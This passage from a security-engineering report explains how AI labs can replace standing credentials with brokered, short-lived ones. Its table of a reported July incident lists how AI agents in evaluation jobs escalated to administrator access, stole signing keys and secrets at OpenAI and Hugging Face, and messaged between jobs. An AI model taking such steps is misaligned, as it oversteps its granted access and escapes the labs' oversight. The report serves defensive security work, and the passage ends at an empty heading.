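The table considers the two limits separately. "Narrower scope" means an account has only the permissions its own task needs. "Shorter lifetime" means tokens expire within an hour and signing keys change every day. A "yes" means the limit would have blocked that step by that route, even if the software flaws remained and the agents still controlled the workload they had taken over. The answers are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by OpenAI or Hugging Face.

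Shorter credential lifetimes would clearly have helped only with the leaked user tokens and the leftover signing key, which had been sitting in readable locations before an agent picked them up. In most other steps, the agents controlled a running workload and either used its access immediately or could get a new credential when the old one expired.

Granting permissions only while they are needed would have limited what some of these credentials opened. If an engineer had to approve each use of Hugging Face's connector, a stolen credential might have opened nothing at 22:43 on a Saturday night. The same rule would have done little to protect OpenAI's package server, because evaluation jobs constantly need packages and a program would have had to approve their requests.

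| Date | Access the agents used | What it led to | Would narrower scope have stopped it? | Would a shorter lifetime have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Shared package-server login | Messages between separate jobs | Yes, if jobs could download packages but store nothing | No, each running job would have a working login |
| 26 May and 8 July | The package server's own outbound access | Internet access | Probably, if the server could contact only approved package sites | No, the server needs its access all day |
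| 26 June | Shared login and a software flaw | Administrator rights on the package server | Perhaps, if the login could not renew tokens | No, the agents created permanent accounts within minutes |
| 9 July | Anonymous access to the package server | One-year tokens | Yes, if the server refused anonymous requests | No, anyone could request another token |
| 10 July | Leaked Hugging Face user tokens | Uploads to Hugging Face | No, if the owners needed to upload datasets | Yes, if the tokens had expired before the agents found them |
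| 11 July | A GPT-5.6 agent's stolen node credentials | Refusal of wider listings and secrets | Narrow scope did stop it | Not needed |
| 11 July | Storage-driver tokens | Root access on Hugging Face nodes | Yes, if the drivers could not create pods across the cluster | No, the agents used the permission at once |
| 11 July | Permission to read cluster secrets | 136 keys in one object | Yes, for most of the keys, if each service had its own secret | No, the agents could read the current keys |
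| 11 July | Shared connector credential | Administrator access to several clusters | Yes, if each cluster had its own credential with limited rights | No, two clusters took one second |
| 11 to 12 July | Private-network key | 181 enrolled devices | Yes, if the key could enrol only approved machines | Partly, since the agents still used it a day after stealing it |
| 12 July | Hugging Face's signing key | Forged tokens and a private file | Yes, if the compromised accounts could not read the key | No, the agents could have read its replacement |
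| 13 July | Code running inside OpenAI's package server | Theft of its signing key | No, the server needed the key to sign tokens | No, the agents would have stolen the current key |
| 19 July | Leftover signing key | New administrator tokens | Yes, if anonymous users could not read the cache | Yes, if OpenAI had replaced the key after 13 July |
| 19 July | Cloud credentials from a compromised worker | 956 secrets | Yes, for all but the few secrets the worker needed | No, the agents could collect new credentials |
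| 19 July | Service accounts with too many permissions | Cluster administrator rights at OpenAI | Probably, although a Linux flaw also gave the agents a node | No, the agents controlled the node |

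## How a temporary credential is requested, issued and withdrawn

A lab that removes standing permissions needs a way to grant workloads access on request. A credential broker is a service that does this by checking each request against policy and issuing a temporary credential. Each credential, called a checked-out credential, has a stated purpose and a fixed expiry.

Expiry alone would have stopped few of the steps in the July breaches, so a broker also has to limit what each credential can access and refuse requests for access that no job needs.

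### One job that copies a checkpoint

Suppose the lab keeps its checkpoints in AWS storage and wants to copy one from its training area to its evaluation area. An engineer submits a job that names the checkpoint (`run-41/step-90000`) and the destination. The job queue records it as job 7731.

1. Kubernetes starts a pod under a service account named `ckpt-copier`, and the kubelet puts an identity token in it. The token lasts ten minutes and names the broker as its audience, so the storage service would reject it. The API server logs the issue of the token.
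2. The job sends the broker this token, its job number, the checkpoint it wants, the actions it needs and how long it needs them. The broker logs the request before deciding on it, so refused requests also leave a record.
3. The broker asks the API server whether the token is valid and the pod still exists. It then checks the queue to confirm that the pod belongs to job 7731, that the engineer named this checkpoint, and that the job has not already had a credential for it. It logs the decision and the rule it applied.
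4. The broker asks AWS for temporary credentials that cover only this copy, and passes them to the job. AWS logs the issue under a session name that contains the job number.
5. The job presents the credentials to the storage service, which checks that they are genuine, unexpired and sufficient for the request. The storage log records each read and write under the same session name.
6. The copy finishes at 10:20 and Kubernetes deletes the pod. The broker logs the end of the job, but the AWS credentials work for another ten minutes because it asked for half an hour.

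| Field | Identity token | Request to the broker | Checked-out credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account `ckpt-copier`, pod `copy-7731` | The identity token | Role `checkpoint-copy`, session `job-7731` |
| Recipient | The broker | The broker | AWS |
| Resource | None | `run-41/step-90000` and the location of the copy | The same two locations |
| Action | None | Read the original, write the copy | Read the original, write the copy |
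| Purpose | None | Job 7731 | Job number in the session name |
| Issued | 10:00:00 | Sent at 10:00:05 | 10:00:06 |
| Expiry | 10:10:00 | Asks for 30 minutes | 10:30:06 |

The identity token doesn't specify a resource, action or purpose because Kubernetes provides no fields for them. *KEP-1205*, the Kubernetes proposal for these tokens, lets the requester choose an audience, a duration and an object, such as a pod, whose deletion invalidates the token. The finished token stores the identity, audience, issue time and expiry in the fields `sub`, `aud`, `iat` and `exp`.

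The limits on the AWS credentials come from a session policy, a set of restrictions that the caller sends with the request. AWS gives the session only the permissions that appear in both the role and the session policy, so the role can cover all 500 of the lab's checkpoints while job 7731 gets access to one. Only the broker should have permission to use the role, because the caller chooses the session policy. If `ckpt-copier` could use the role directly, an intruder in its pod could request it without a session policy.

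### The first credential

The job needed an identity token before it could request a credential from the broker. If it had to present a stored password to get that token, the lab would have replaced one standing secret with another. Workload identity avoids this because the platform running the workload confirms the workload's identity from facts the platform can observe.

SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, assumes that a workload starts with no secret and forbids the service that issues identities from requiring one. The service must identify the caller another way, such as by using the operating system's kernel to find which process opened the connection.

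SPIRE is one implementation of the standard. It has a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a helper program on every node. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) Engineers give the server a list of registration entries, each of which ties an identity to the properties a workload must have to receive it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens on an AWS machine:

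1. The helper gets an identity document for the machine from AWS and sends it to the server.
2. The server asks AWS to confirm the document, then issues the helper a certificate of its own.
3. The server sends the helper the registration entries that apply to its node. The helper requests certificates for those workloads in advance and stores them.
4. A workload asks the helper for its identity. The helper gets the process number from the kernel and uses it to look up other properties, such as the Kubernetes service account and namespace.
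5. The helper compares these properties with the registration entries and returns the matching certificate.

AWS cannot confirm the identity of a machine in a lab's own data centre. SPIRE can instead check a private key held in the machine's security chip, or accept a join token, which is a single-use password that an operator supplies.

None of this protects the lab from someone with root on the node, who can read the helper's stored certificates or impersonate the workloads there. The server limits the damage by sending each helper only the entries for its own node. But if a research cluster lets any job run on any of 1,000 machines, the simplest configuration registers every workload for the whole group, so all 1,000 helpers hold certificates for all the workloads. A lab could reserve a small group of nodes for jobs that handle weights and register those jobs only there.

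SPIFFE also defends against a trick agents used in the July incident, when they made a server fetch addresses on their behalf. Every request for an identity must carry a fixed extra label, which an intruder who controls only the address usually can't add. The label doesn't help once the intruder can run code on the machine.

### SPIFFE, Kubernetes, AWS and Vault

SPIFFE certificates and Kubernetes tokens establish who is asking, and the system that receives them decides what that identity may do. AWS role credentials give access directly, as do credentials from Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing secrets. In HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management*, an application asks for access to a system such as a database, and Vault generates temporary credentials with a lease that sets how long they last. A sample lease in HashiCorp's *lease* documentation has an ID that begins `database/creds/readonly`,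 lasts five minutes and is marked as renewable.

| Design | What the requester presents | What the credential gives | Lifetime | Early withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | Nothing, because the platform identifies the process | An identity | Usually minutes to hours | Stop renewing it, or publish a list of revoked certificates |
| Kubernetes pod token | Nothing, because the kubelet requests it | An identity, with whatever roles the account has | One hour by default, but often extended to a year | Delete the pod |
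| AWS role credentials | Existing AWS credentials, or a token from an identity provider that AWS trusts | The role's permissions, narrowed by any session policy | 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, with a default of one hour | Deny all access to sessions issued before a chosen time |
| Vault lease | A Vault token | Temporary credentials for the target system | Set by the lab | Revoke one lease, or every lease under a path |

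Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* gives the default token lifetime as one hour, and the kubelet requests a token for 3,607 seconds. But a setting on the API server extends automatically mounted tokens to as much as a year, so that older programs that never reload their token keep working. This extension explains the 365-day sample token in the Kubernetes guide. The setting is on by default, according to Gardener, an open-source system for running Kubernetes clusters. A lab that believes it has one-hour tokens can check the actual lifetime by looking at the expiry in one of them.

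Lifetimes can also add up when a workload exchanges one credential for another. An AWS role can accept a Kubernetes token as proof of identity without a broker. Kubernetes warns that an outside service that checks the token only against the cluster's published keys will not detect that the pod has been deleted. An intruder who copies a new one-hour token could exchange it 59 minutes later for a one-hour AWS session and have almost two hours of access, even if Kubernetes deleted the pod in the first minute. The broker in the example avoids this by checking with the API server that the pod still exists.

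### Renewal and revocation

A job that will run longer than its credential lasts has to renew it. Vault counts the renewed time from the moment of the request, not from the end of the current lease, so a job that has 50 minutes left on its lease but needs only ten can shorten the lease by requesting ten. The system behind the credential may ignore the requested time, so HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* tells developers to check the duration returned.

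In Kubernetes, the kubelet writes a new token to the pod's file, but the program has to reread the file to get it. The Kubernetes documentation suggests rereading it on a schedule, such as every five minutes. Code that reads its token only at startup will fail when that token expires. SPIFFE workloads keep a connection open and receive new certificates over it. If an update leaves out an identity the workload used to have, the workload should stop using that identity under the SPIFFE specification. Compliant software will stop, but an intruder with a copy of the credential can ignore the rule.

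To cut off an intruder before a credential expires, the lab has to revoke it. Vault does this most directly, since revoking a lease for AWS keys deletes the keys from AWS. A single command can revoke every lease whose ID starts with a given path, and revoking a Vault token also revokes every lease a client created with that token.

Because AWS cannot recall a set of role credentials in the same way, an administrator adds a rule to the role that denies everything to sessions issued before a certain time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this cuts off every current session of the role and that users can lose unsaved work. If 40 copying jobs share the role, stopping one intruder interrupts all 40. Workloads can then request new credentials, as can an intruder who still controls one, so responders should first block that workload's account at the broker and delete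 its pod.

Kubernetes has no command for cancelling a pod's token, so an engineer has to delete the pod. This matters little for a short evaluation, but a training run loses its work since the last checkpoint. Google Cloud's access tokens for service accounts last between five minutes and 12 hours, and Google Cloud's *Token types* lists them as impossible to revoke. A lab that uses them should choose a lifetime near the bottom of that range for anything sensitive.

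### Who approves a machine's request

Badman and Kosinski explain that a service account requests access through an automated call, and that a policy sets the justification and time frame in advance. The stated purpose is therefore just a field in the request, and an intruder can fill it in as easily as a legitimate job can.

Approving requests by fixed rules takes the least effort. For example, a rule might let `ckpt-copier` read any checkpoint in the training area for up to half an hour at a time. This prevents the account from accessing anything else, but an intruder in its pod can still get any checkpoint at any hour.

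It is stricter to tie each grant to a scheduled job, as the broker does for job 7731, but the check is no more reliable than the job queue. If `eval-launcher` can submit jobs, someone who takes it over can submit one that copies a different checkpoint, and the job's record in the queue will be genuine. The lab can prevent this by requiring engineers to sign each job description under their own login, with a key the launcher does not have, and having the broker verify the signature.

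For model weights, the lab can require approval from two people who did not submit the job. They should approve the job when the engineer submits it, because jobs would wait overnight if the approvers had to respond to each request as it arrived. The broker can store their approval together with the checkpoint's name, the destination and a fingerprint of the program that will run. A change to any of these would require a new approval.

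Suppose each approval takes three minutes. If the lab copies 40 checkpoints a day, two approvals for each take four hours of staff time. The 1,800 occasional accounts in the earlier example could run 18,000 short jobs a day, and two approvals for each of those would take 1,800 hours. A lab can therefore have people approve bulk copies of weights, but not every evaluation that loads a model. Even with 40 similar requests a day, approvers may stop reading them carefully.

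OpenAI's AccessManager similarly routes employees' requests to human approvers. A service account may request access when no approver is awake, so its approval needs to be attached to a job.

### How long a stolen credential works

If an intruder copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, the credential stays useful for half that lifetime on average. That average is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, which is 2,160 times shorter.

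Renewing tokens early slightly increases the average time a stolen token remains valid. If a workload replaces its token after a fraction r of its lifetime T, an intruder never finds one older than rT, and the average time left is T(1 − r/2). Kubernetes replaces a one-hour token after 48 minutes, so a stolen copy has 36 minutes left on average. Replacing it after 30 minutes raises this to 45. An intruder who can choose when to steal the token will wait for a new one and have the full hour.

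All these figures assume that the intruder copies the credential and leaves. An intruder who stays in control of the workload has access for as long as they stay, plus the time left on the last credential they copied.

| Time in control of the workload | Average access with 90-day keys | Average access with one-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the credential and leaves | 45 days | 30 minutes |
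| 13 hours | 45 days and 13 hours | 13 hours and 30 minutes |
| 30 days | 75 days | 30 days and 30 minutes |

The advantage falls from a factor of 2,160 to 81 after 13 hours and to 2.5 after 30 days. OpenAI's agents took about 13 hours at Hugging Face. One-hour tokens would have helped there mainly after responders had removed the agents from the workloads, because any copied tokens would have stopped working within the hour. With long-lived keys, responders have to find and replace every key the intruder might have seen.

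### Tokens bound to a key or a machine

The tokens described so far work for anyone who has a copy. A key-bound token works only with a private key. The token contains the matching public key, and the sender includes a proof signed with the private key.

The sample token in SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID*, a specification still in development, lasts one hour. Its `sub` field names the workload, `exp` gives the expiry time, `jti` is a unique identifier for the token and `cnf` holds the workload's public key. A service must reject the token unless the sender proves it holds the matching private key. Someone who found only the token in a log or a public dataset, which is where OpenAI's agents found the Hugging Face user tokens, could not use it.

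A good proof covers one action with specific parameters and expires within seconds, so an eavesdropper who intercepts it cannot use it for something else. Tokens that require such a proof are less dangerous if stolen, so SPIFFE accepts lifetimes of minutes to hours for them. It strongly recommends lifetimes of seconds to a few minutes for its ordinary bearer tokens.

This protection is weaker against an intruder inside the workload. SPIFFE's interface gives the workload an unencrypted private key along with the token, so an intruder can copy both and use them from another machine. To bind a token to one machine, the lab has to keep the private key in hardware it can't be copied from, such as a security chip. An intruder who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign requests, but only through that machine, so responders can end the access by disconnecting it.

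Kubernetes also calls its pod tokens "bound", but this means only that they stop working once the pod is gone. Each token includes the name of the pod's node, but the API server doesn't check that name when someone uses the token.

Some key-bound credentials are already in use. Google Cloud offers a separate kind of identity for AI agents and says that the identity's access tokens are tied to the agent's own certificate. Workloads do not share these identities by default, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. The general token format, described in *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) from the internet standards body IETF, is still a draft. A lab does not have to wait for it, because certificates already offer the same protection for connections between services.

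### If an intruder takes over the broker

The broker in the example can at any time use a role that covers all 500 checkpoints. The lab has moved this standing permission from its jobs to the broker, which makes the broker the most valuable target in the cluster. The change is still worthwhile if the broker runs only code that the lab has reviewed and few people can log in to it, because one such service is easier to guard than 2,000 workloads.

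*The Disposable Identity* (McKinnon, 2026) describes a system of this kind in production, which processes files of genomic and clinical data for a US federal agency and creates a separate AWS credential for every file. Previously, one stolen account could have given access to the whole storage area for up to 90 days. McKinnon says that a compromise of the broker would now expose access for 900 seconds, the shortest lifetime AWS allows for role credentials. That limit applies only to credentials an intruder has already taken, because someone who still controls the broker can keep issuing more.

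A stolen signing key is harder to detect. Its holder can make tokens on another machine, as agents did with the key they found in OpenAI's package server, and the broker's log will contain no record of them. A lab can look for forged tokens by checking that every token number in a storage service's log also appears in the issuer's log. SPIFFE recommends the `jti` field for matching the two. The number does not always identify a single job, since two copies of a workload on the same node may receive the same token.

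Labs can also keep the signing key outside the API server, in a separate system called an external signer that signs tokens for the server. Kubernetes has had stable support for external signers since version 1.36. An intruder in the API server might still get tokens from the signer but could not steal the key.

Replacing a signing key without interrupting jobs takes at least as long as the longest token lifetime. The API server can accept tokens signed with several different keys, so an engineer can introduce a new key, wait for the last token signed with the old one to expire, and then remove the old key. This takes about an hour with true one-hour tokens, but a year with tokens that Kubernetes has extended to a year, unless the lab restarts its pods. If a key is stolen, the lab has to remove it immediately, which invalidates genuine tokens as well as forged ones.

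### If the broker stops working

If the broker fails, new jobs can't get credentials, and running jobs lose access when their current ones expire. If jobs started at different times and replace their one-hour tokens every 30 minutes, each token has between 30 and 60 minutes left when the broker fails. No running job loses access in the first 30 minutes, about half have lost it after 45 minutes, and all have lost it after an hour. If jobs instead replace tokens after 80% of their lifetime, as Kubernetes does, each token has between 12 and 60 minutes left.

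Longer token lifetimes give engineers more time for repairs, but they also let thieves use stolen tokens for longer. A 12-hour token replaced after six hours lets jobs survive an outage of at least six hours, but a stolen copy works for nine hours on average. Renewing tokens more often has a smaller drawback. If jobs replace a one-hour token every ten minutes, they can all survive a 50-minute outage, but the broker handles three times as many renewals as it would if they replaced it every 30 minutes.

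Running brokers in several places lets callers switch to another if one stops responding. AWS, for example, has separate regional addresses for its credential service. SPIFFE warns that if every workload receives new credentials at the same moment, some software may restart all its copies at once, and suggests spreading the updates out. Spreading out requests also helps when thousands of jobs are waiting for a broker to return.

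Ordinary use also involves some delay. AWS took an average of 180 milliseconds to issue each credential in McKinnon's system. For 18,000 jobs a day, that adds up to 54 minutes of waiting across the whole cluster, which no one would notice. But a data loader that requested a credential for each of a million small files, one after another, would wait 50 hours, so one credential per job is more realistic for training data than one per file. McKinnon also reports a timing bug under heavy load and difficulty with debugging. By the time engineers try to reproduce a failed request, its credential no longer exists, so they have to rely on the logs.

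### Emergency access

When the broker breaks, engineers can't use it to get the permissions they need to repair it. A lab therefore needs emergency access, a heavily logged route to high permissions for when the normal route fails. In the version Badman and Kosinski describe, an engineer gets elevated access without waiting for approval, but the access expires quickly and using it immediately triggers an alert.

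The emergency credential must not depend on the broker, its signing key or the cluster it runs in. That makes it a standing permission, and an unusually powerful one. The lab could keep it in a sealed store that takes two engineers to open, and change the credential after every use. Badman and Kosinski describe vaults that automatically change a shared account's password when the session ends.

The emergency account should be able to restart and reconfigure the broker but not copy the weights, which repairs do not require. This limit is difficult to enforce if the account is also a cluster administrator, because it can then start a pod under any service account. The storage service or the broker would have to keep enforcing the two-person rule for weights during the emergency, even if that delays some jobs.

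An intruder might also cause the emergency. In July, traffic from OpenAI's agents made the package server unavailable, apparently by accident. An intruder who overloaded a broker on purpose could push engineers into using their most powerful credential on a machine the intruder was already watching. Responders should check what caused an outage before they open the sealed store, and use the credential only from a machine that runs no research jobs. They also need to practise using emergency access, or they may not discover that the emergency certificate has expired until an outage.

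## Moving a large cluster from standing to temporary access

Installing a credential broker doesn't remove the permissions that accounts already hold. In the hypothetical lab with 2,000 service accounts, engineers have to move every job to the broker and then remove its old permissions, while training runs and evaluations continue. A job stops if they remove a permission too early, but if they never remove it, the account keeps its standing access and the broker is only a second route to the same data.

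The table's order resembles that in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025), which starts with an inventory of human and machine identities, then moves the most dangerous access before the rest.

| Step | What can break | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every service account and its owner | Jobs under accounts that seem unused, if engineers switch them off | Restore the saved permissions |
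| 2. Map what each account can reach | Nothing | Not needed |
| 3. Compare granted permissions with used ones | Rare jobs, if engineers remove permissions on this evidence alone | Restore the permission with an expiry date |
| 4. Rank accounts by what they can reach | Nothing, though a bad ranking leaves dangerous accounts until last | Change the ranking |
| 5. Split shared accounts | Programs and access lists that contain the old account's name | Point the job back at the old account |
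| 6. Replace stored keys with workload identity | Programs that accept only a key | Switch the old key back on |
| 7. Run old and new routes side by side | Little, though the old route can hide failures in the new one | Turn off the new route |
| 8. Enforce the new route | Jobs that still depend on the old one | Lift the block for one account for a few days |
| 9. Delete the old grants | Jobs that run every few months | Recreate the grant from saved configuration, with an expiry date |
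| 10. Stop standing permissions from returning | Urgent changes that fail the new checks | Have a second engineer approve a temporary exception |

The lab can list, map and rank all 2,000 accounts, then take them through the remaining steps in batches. The first batch should be a few harmless accounts, because it will expose mistakes in the procedure.

### Finding the accounts and mapping their reach

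Kubernetes can list its own service accounts, but the evaluation job described earlier also relied on credentials for an image registry, a package server, a storage service and a results service. Engineers also need a list of users from each of those systems and from every database that jobs log in to. They should record a team as the owner of each account, because individuals leave.

Some accounts will turn out to have no owner, and these deserve attention early. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* notes that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an account without multifactor authentication in an old test environment.

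Disabling an ownerless account for a few months is safer than deleting it. Kubernetes has no setting to disable a service account, so engineers should save copies of its role bindings, remove them, and leave the account in place. If they deleted an account that a job still needed, recreating it under the same name would give it a different internal ID, and the API server would reject tokens issued to the old account.

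The map of reach starts with the accounts that can read something sensitive and works backwards to the accounts that can control them. Suppose 20 accounts can read unreleased weights, ten launchers can start pods under those accounts, and 150 build jobs can change the launchers' code. Then 180 accounts can reach the weights, although a list of held permissions would show only 20. The map also shows that the easiest fix is to remove the build jobs' ability to change launcher code, which cuts the total by 150 without changing any evaluations.

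Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the latest progress report on its company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, also recommends prioritising combined attack paths over isolated findings. Microsoft built a system of AI agents that looks for these paths by examining a service's code, identity settings, network and running state together. The company's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. That figure reflects how often the system raises false alarms, but a lab would also want to know how many real paths it missed.

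### Comparing granted permissions with used ones

Access logs can show which permissions an account has actually used, and the rest are candidates for removal. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (2024), by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, describes a program that automates this comparison for AWS. The program starts with an existing policy and a log of the requests it allowed over, for example, 90 days. It looks for the tightest policy that still allows every logged request, allows nothing the original did not, and keeps the original's structure so that an engineer can read the changes.

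In their worked example, the original policy lets teaching assistants perform any storage action beginning with "Get" on all of a class's files. After analyzing a practice session, the program restricts them to the basic read action in the autumn term's folder. On real AWS roles, the revised policies allowed 99% fewer actions in the best case. They still allowed every request in a set that the researchers had held back from the program.

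The program does not limit the policy to the exact files in the log, because such a policy would fail on the next new file. For example, if an account's log contains `run-41/step-80000` and `run-41/step-90000`, a policy limited to those two checkpoints would block the next one, while a policy covering every run would allow all 500. Logs can therefore set the outer limit of a role, but the broker still has to choose the one checkpoint for each job.

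D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests. A lab cannot assume this if its own models run commands under the account. If OpenAI had generated policies from the logs of its package server in June 2026, the agents' uploads would have looked like a legitimate need.

A more common error is to remove a permission because the job that needs it did not run during the logging period. If a job runs every T days and the log covers W days from a random starting point, the chance that the log includes at least one run is W/T, up to a maximum of 1. A job that runs once every 90 days therefore has a one-in-three chance of appearing in 30 days of logs. A lab with 60 such jobs would, on average, see 20 of them and mistakenly remove permissions from the other 40.

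Logs are more likely to miss irregular jobs. If runs come at random, 90 days apart on average, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−W/T), where W is the length of the log and T is the average gap between runs. That is 28% for a 30-day log and 63% for a 90-day log. The lab would need about 270 days of logs to have a 95% chance. But the identity-security company SlashID points out that the permission analysers built into AWS and Google Cloud look back at most 90 days, so an annual recovery exercise would have about a one-in-four chance of showing up.

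Logs can also omit actions that accounts took. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warned that AWS's main log did not record many actions, so policies built from it could miss vital permissions. That warning is five years old, but a lab can easily test its own logging by having a test account perform each kind of action and checking which ones appear in the log.

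Engineers can reduce these errors by searching the code for calls that need a permission, reading the scheduler's list of future jobs, and asking owners about recovery procedures. Running the rare job on purpose is even better. If engineers still doubt whether an account needs a standing permission, they can remove it and let the account request it back through the broker, with a person's approval. The annual job then waits for an approver instead of failing. This works for a recovery exercise at noon on a weekday, but not for a program that uses a permission only when a machine crashes at night, so engineers should test crash handling before they remove any of its permissions.

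Netflix uses software to remove unused permissions and relies on restoring them quickly when a removal is wrong. In a 2018 talk, McPeak, then a senior security engineer there, argued that a central team could not work out every application's needs by hand without slowing development. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec's summary of the design, each new application starts with a basic set of AWS permissions. A program called Repokid then monitors the application, removes the permissions it does not use, and restores them if Repokid detects a failure.

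If removing a permission makes a web request fail, someone can restore the permission and retry the request, but a training run that cannot save its work may lose that work before the permission is restored. Netflix's *Repokid* is also coarse. According to its documentation, it removes permissions for whole services that a role never uses. An account that reads one checkpoint uses the storage service, so it would keep its access to the other 499 checkpoints.

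### Ranking accounts and splitting shared ones

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book on secure and reliable systems, suggests sorting data and actions into a few classes before choosing controls, because protecting everything equally costs too much. Its example has three classes, and nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive one.

An AI lab would put unreleased weights, stored secrets and the cluster's control plane (the components that run it, such as the API server) in that class. It would then rank each account by the most sensitive thing it can reach, and break ties by counting how many other accounts can take it over. Hugging Face's storage drivers would have ranked near the top because they could create pods anywhere in the cluster, even though they had no obvious connection with valuable data.

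Accounts that several workloads share are harder to move, because their logs combine the access of all those workloads. If 40 kinds of evaluation run under `eval-runner`, the log may show that the account reads test answers without showing which evaluation needed them. The lab has to give each kind its own account and then observe what each account uses. It is better to start each new account with an estimate of the permissions it needs and correct the estimate in a test environment. Copying the old role to all 40 would leave 40 accounts with broad access instead of one.

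Barrett and colleagues describe how to test permissions before changing them. Engineers list what an account should be able to do, make it attempt a range of actions, and compare the results with the list. The attempts should include some that ought to fail, because a test that only confirms the job runs would also pass under an administrator account.

Splitting an account breaks anything that refers to the old name. For example, the results service may accept scores only from `eval-runner`, and the new accounts may be unable to read files that the old one created. Engineers can reverse the change by editing the job's specification if they have not yet deleted the old account. They cannot replace a shared key for a package server until the server can distinguish between jobs.

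Some applications need more than a new account. In *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*, Kannan (2025), Microsoft's deputy security chief for those products, discusses internal applications that could read customer content without proving that they were acting for a user. He reports that engineers often had to redesign the existing system. For example, an application that had to read certain SharePoint sites got permission to read selected sites instead of all of them. The work covered more than 1,000 cases of high-privilege access and involved more than 200 engineers.

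### Replacing stored keys and running both routes

Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative identity overview* lists, as one of the initiative's objectives, replacing long-lived secrets such as service account credentials with identities that the platform manages. The hard part in practice is finding every copy of the old secret. The same key may be in a secret object, a container image, a researcher's notebook and an old script copied from a colleague. The issuing system's log can show when and from where someone last used the key, which usually leads to the forgotten copies.

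During the migration, a job can try workload identity first and use the stored key only if that fails. Each use of the stored key should create a log entry and alert the job's owner, because the fallback would otherwise hide failures of workload identity. If 300 runs finish without a fallback, the lab can be about 95% confident that workload identity fails in fewer than 1% of runs, assuming later runs resemble the first 300.

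Google followed this pattern when it removed remote shell access to its machines. According to its June 2026 description of its production security, the company first put all remote shell logins through a central system that authorised and recorded them. It replaced shell access with narrow interfaces for teams that ran a known set of commands, and gave teams that could not predict their commands a proxy that checks each command before running it. Google then removed direct access to production machines for most staff. The recorded commands presumably helped it work out what the replacements had to do.

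Keeping standing access alongside temporary access does not make the lab safer, because an intruder can still use the standing permissions. This overlap can also last much longer than planned. Microsoft's network isolation controls have a learning mode, which observes traffic before engineers turn on blocking. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* lists more than 1.1 million resources in that mode and about 500,000 in enforced mode as of November 2025. These figures are for networks, not accounts, but the same could easily happen to a lab's permissions. Each batch of accounts should have an end date for the overlap, and the lab should count an account as migrated only when its old permission no longer works.

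### Enforcing the new route and deleting the old grants

Blocking old access is easier to reverse than deleting it. In AWS, engineers can add a rule that denies the old access while leaving the original grant in place, then remove the rule if a job fails. Kubernetes roles cannot deny access, so engineers have to remove the role binding and keep a copy ready to restore. In either system, they should start with a small share of jobs and check that those work before continuing. They should also restore access one account at a time, since a single switch would give all 2,000 accounts their old access back whenever one job failed.

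Kannan describes more forceful enforcement, in which Microsoft retired the old login protocols that made broad access possible. This stops all applications from getting broad access that way at once, including any that the review missed, but it also breaks any that still depend on the protocols.

Some refusals will be mistakes, and engineers need to diagnose them quickly. Barrett and colleagues propose that a refusal include a reference code, which the caller can send to the security team or use to request temporary access. The code should not explain the rule to an unknown caller, because an intruder could work out the policy by collecting explanations. In an AI lab, the caller may be a model that reads every error message, so the full reason should go to the job's owner, not the job's output.

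Small error rates matter in a busy cluster. If the lab runs 18,000 jobs a day and the new rules wrongly refuse 1% of them, 180 jobs fail. Diagnosing these failures at 15 minutes each takes 45 hours of staff time a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, it takes 4.5 hours.

The new system also needs fallbacks so that an outage doesn't stop all work. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk on Google's programme for removing direct human access to production, gives one for each part. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone by giving a written reason, and the request should alert the security team. If the proxy's own dependencies are down, its operators can switch it to an emergency mode that stores audit records locally. If the proxy itself is down, engineers can request temporary membership of the groups that used to have permanent access.

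When an old grant has gone unused for longer than the slowest job's interval, the lab can delete it. If the grant is left behind a deny rule indefinitely, someone may remove that rule years later and reopen access that everybody has forgotten. The lab should keep the saved configuration in version control so that an engineer can recreate the grant with an expiry date if an annual job fails.

### Training runs that outlive their credentials

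A training run can last for months, so it has to renew its credentials as it runs. In a 60-day run, a process that replaces its one-hour token every 30 minutes makes 2,880 renewals. If one renewal in 10,000 fails at random and the run stops at the first failure, it has a 25% chance of stopping for this reason alone. If 1,000 machines each renew their own token, the chance of stopping on the first day is 99%.

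Retrying removes almost all of this risk. A program that retries every minute gets about 30 attempts before its old token expires, and random errors will almost never make all of them fail. A long broker outage will make them all fail, so the program has to be able to survive one.

A training run needs credentials only to fetch training data and save checkpoints, so it can continue for a while during a broker outage. It can keep a few hours of data on local disks, write a checkpoint there, and upload it once the broker recovers. Those disks then hold copies of the weights, so the lab has to protect and erase them.

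Approval also has to last for the whole run without becoming permanent. The people who approve the run can also approve an end date, and the broker can renew credentials until then as long as the scheduler lists the run as active. Runs often take longer than planned, so the owner should get a warning a week before the end date. Otherwise the credentials will expire and stop a healthy run.

Engineers can test all this in a two-hour trial instead of waiting for months. If tokens last ten minutes and the kubelet replaces them after eight, the trial includes about 15 renewals. The trial broker should refuse some requests and go offline for more than ten minutes, to show whether the program retries and saves its work locally.

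A run that began before the migration is best moved when it next restarts from a checkpoint for some other reason. Its program may have read its key only once, at the start, in which case switching to temporary credentials would mean a restart. Until the run is moved, the old grant must stay, but the lab should set it to expire on the run's planned end date and include it on the list of exceptions.

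### Preventing regrowth

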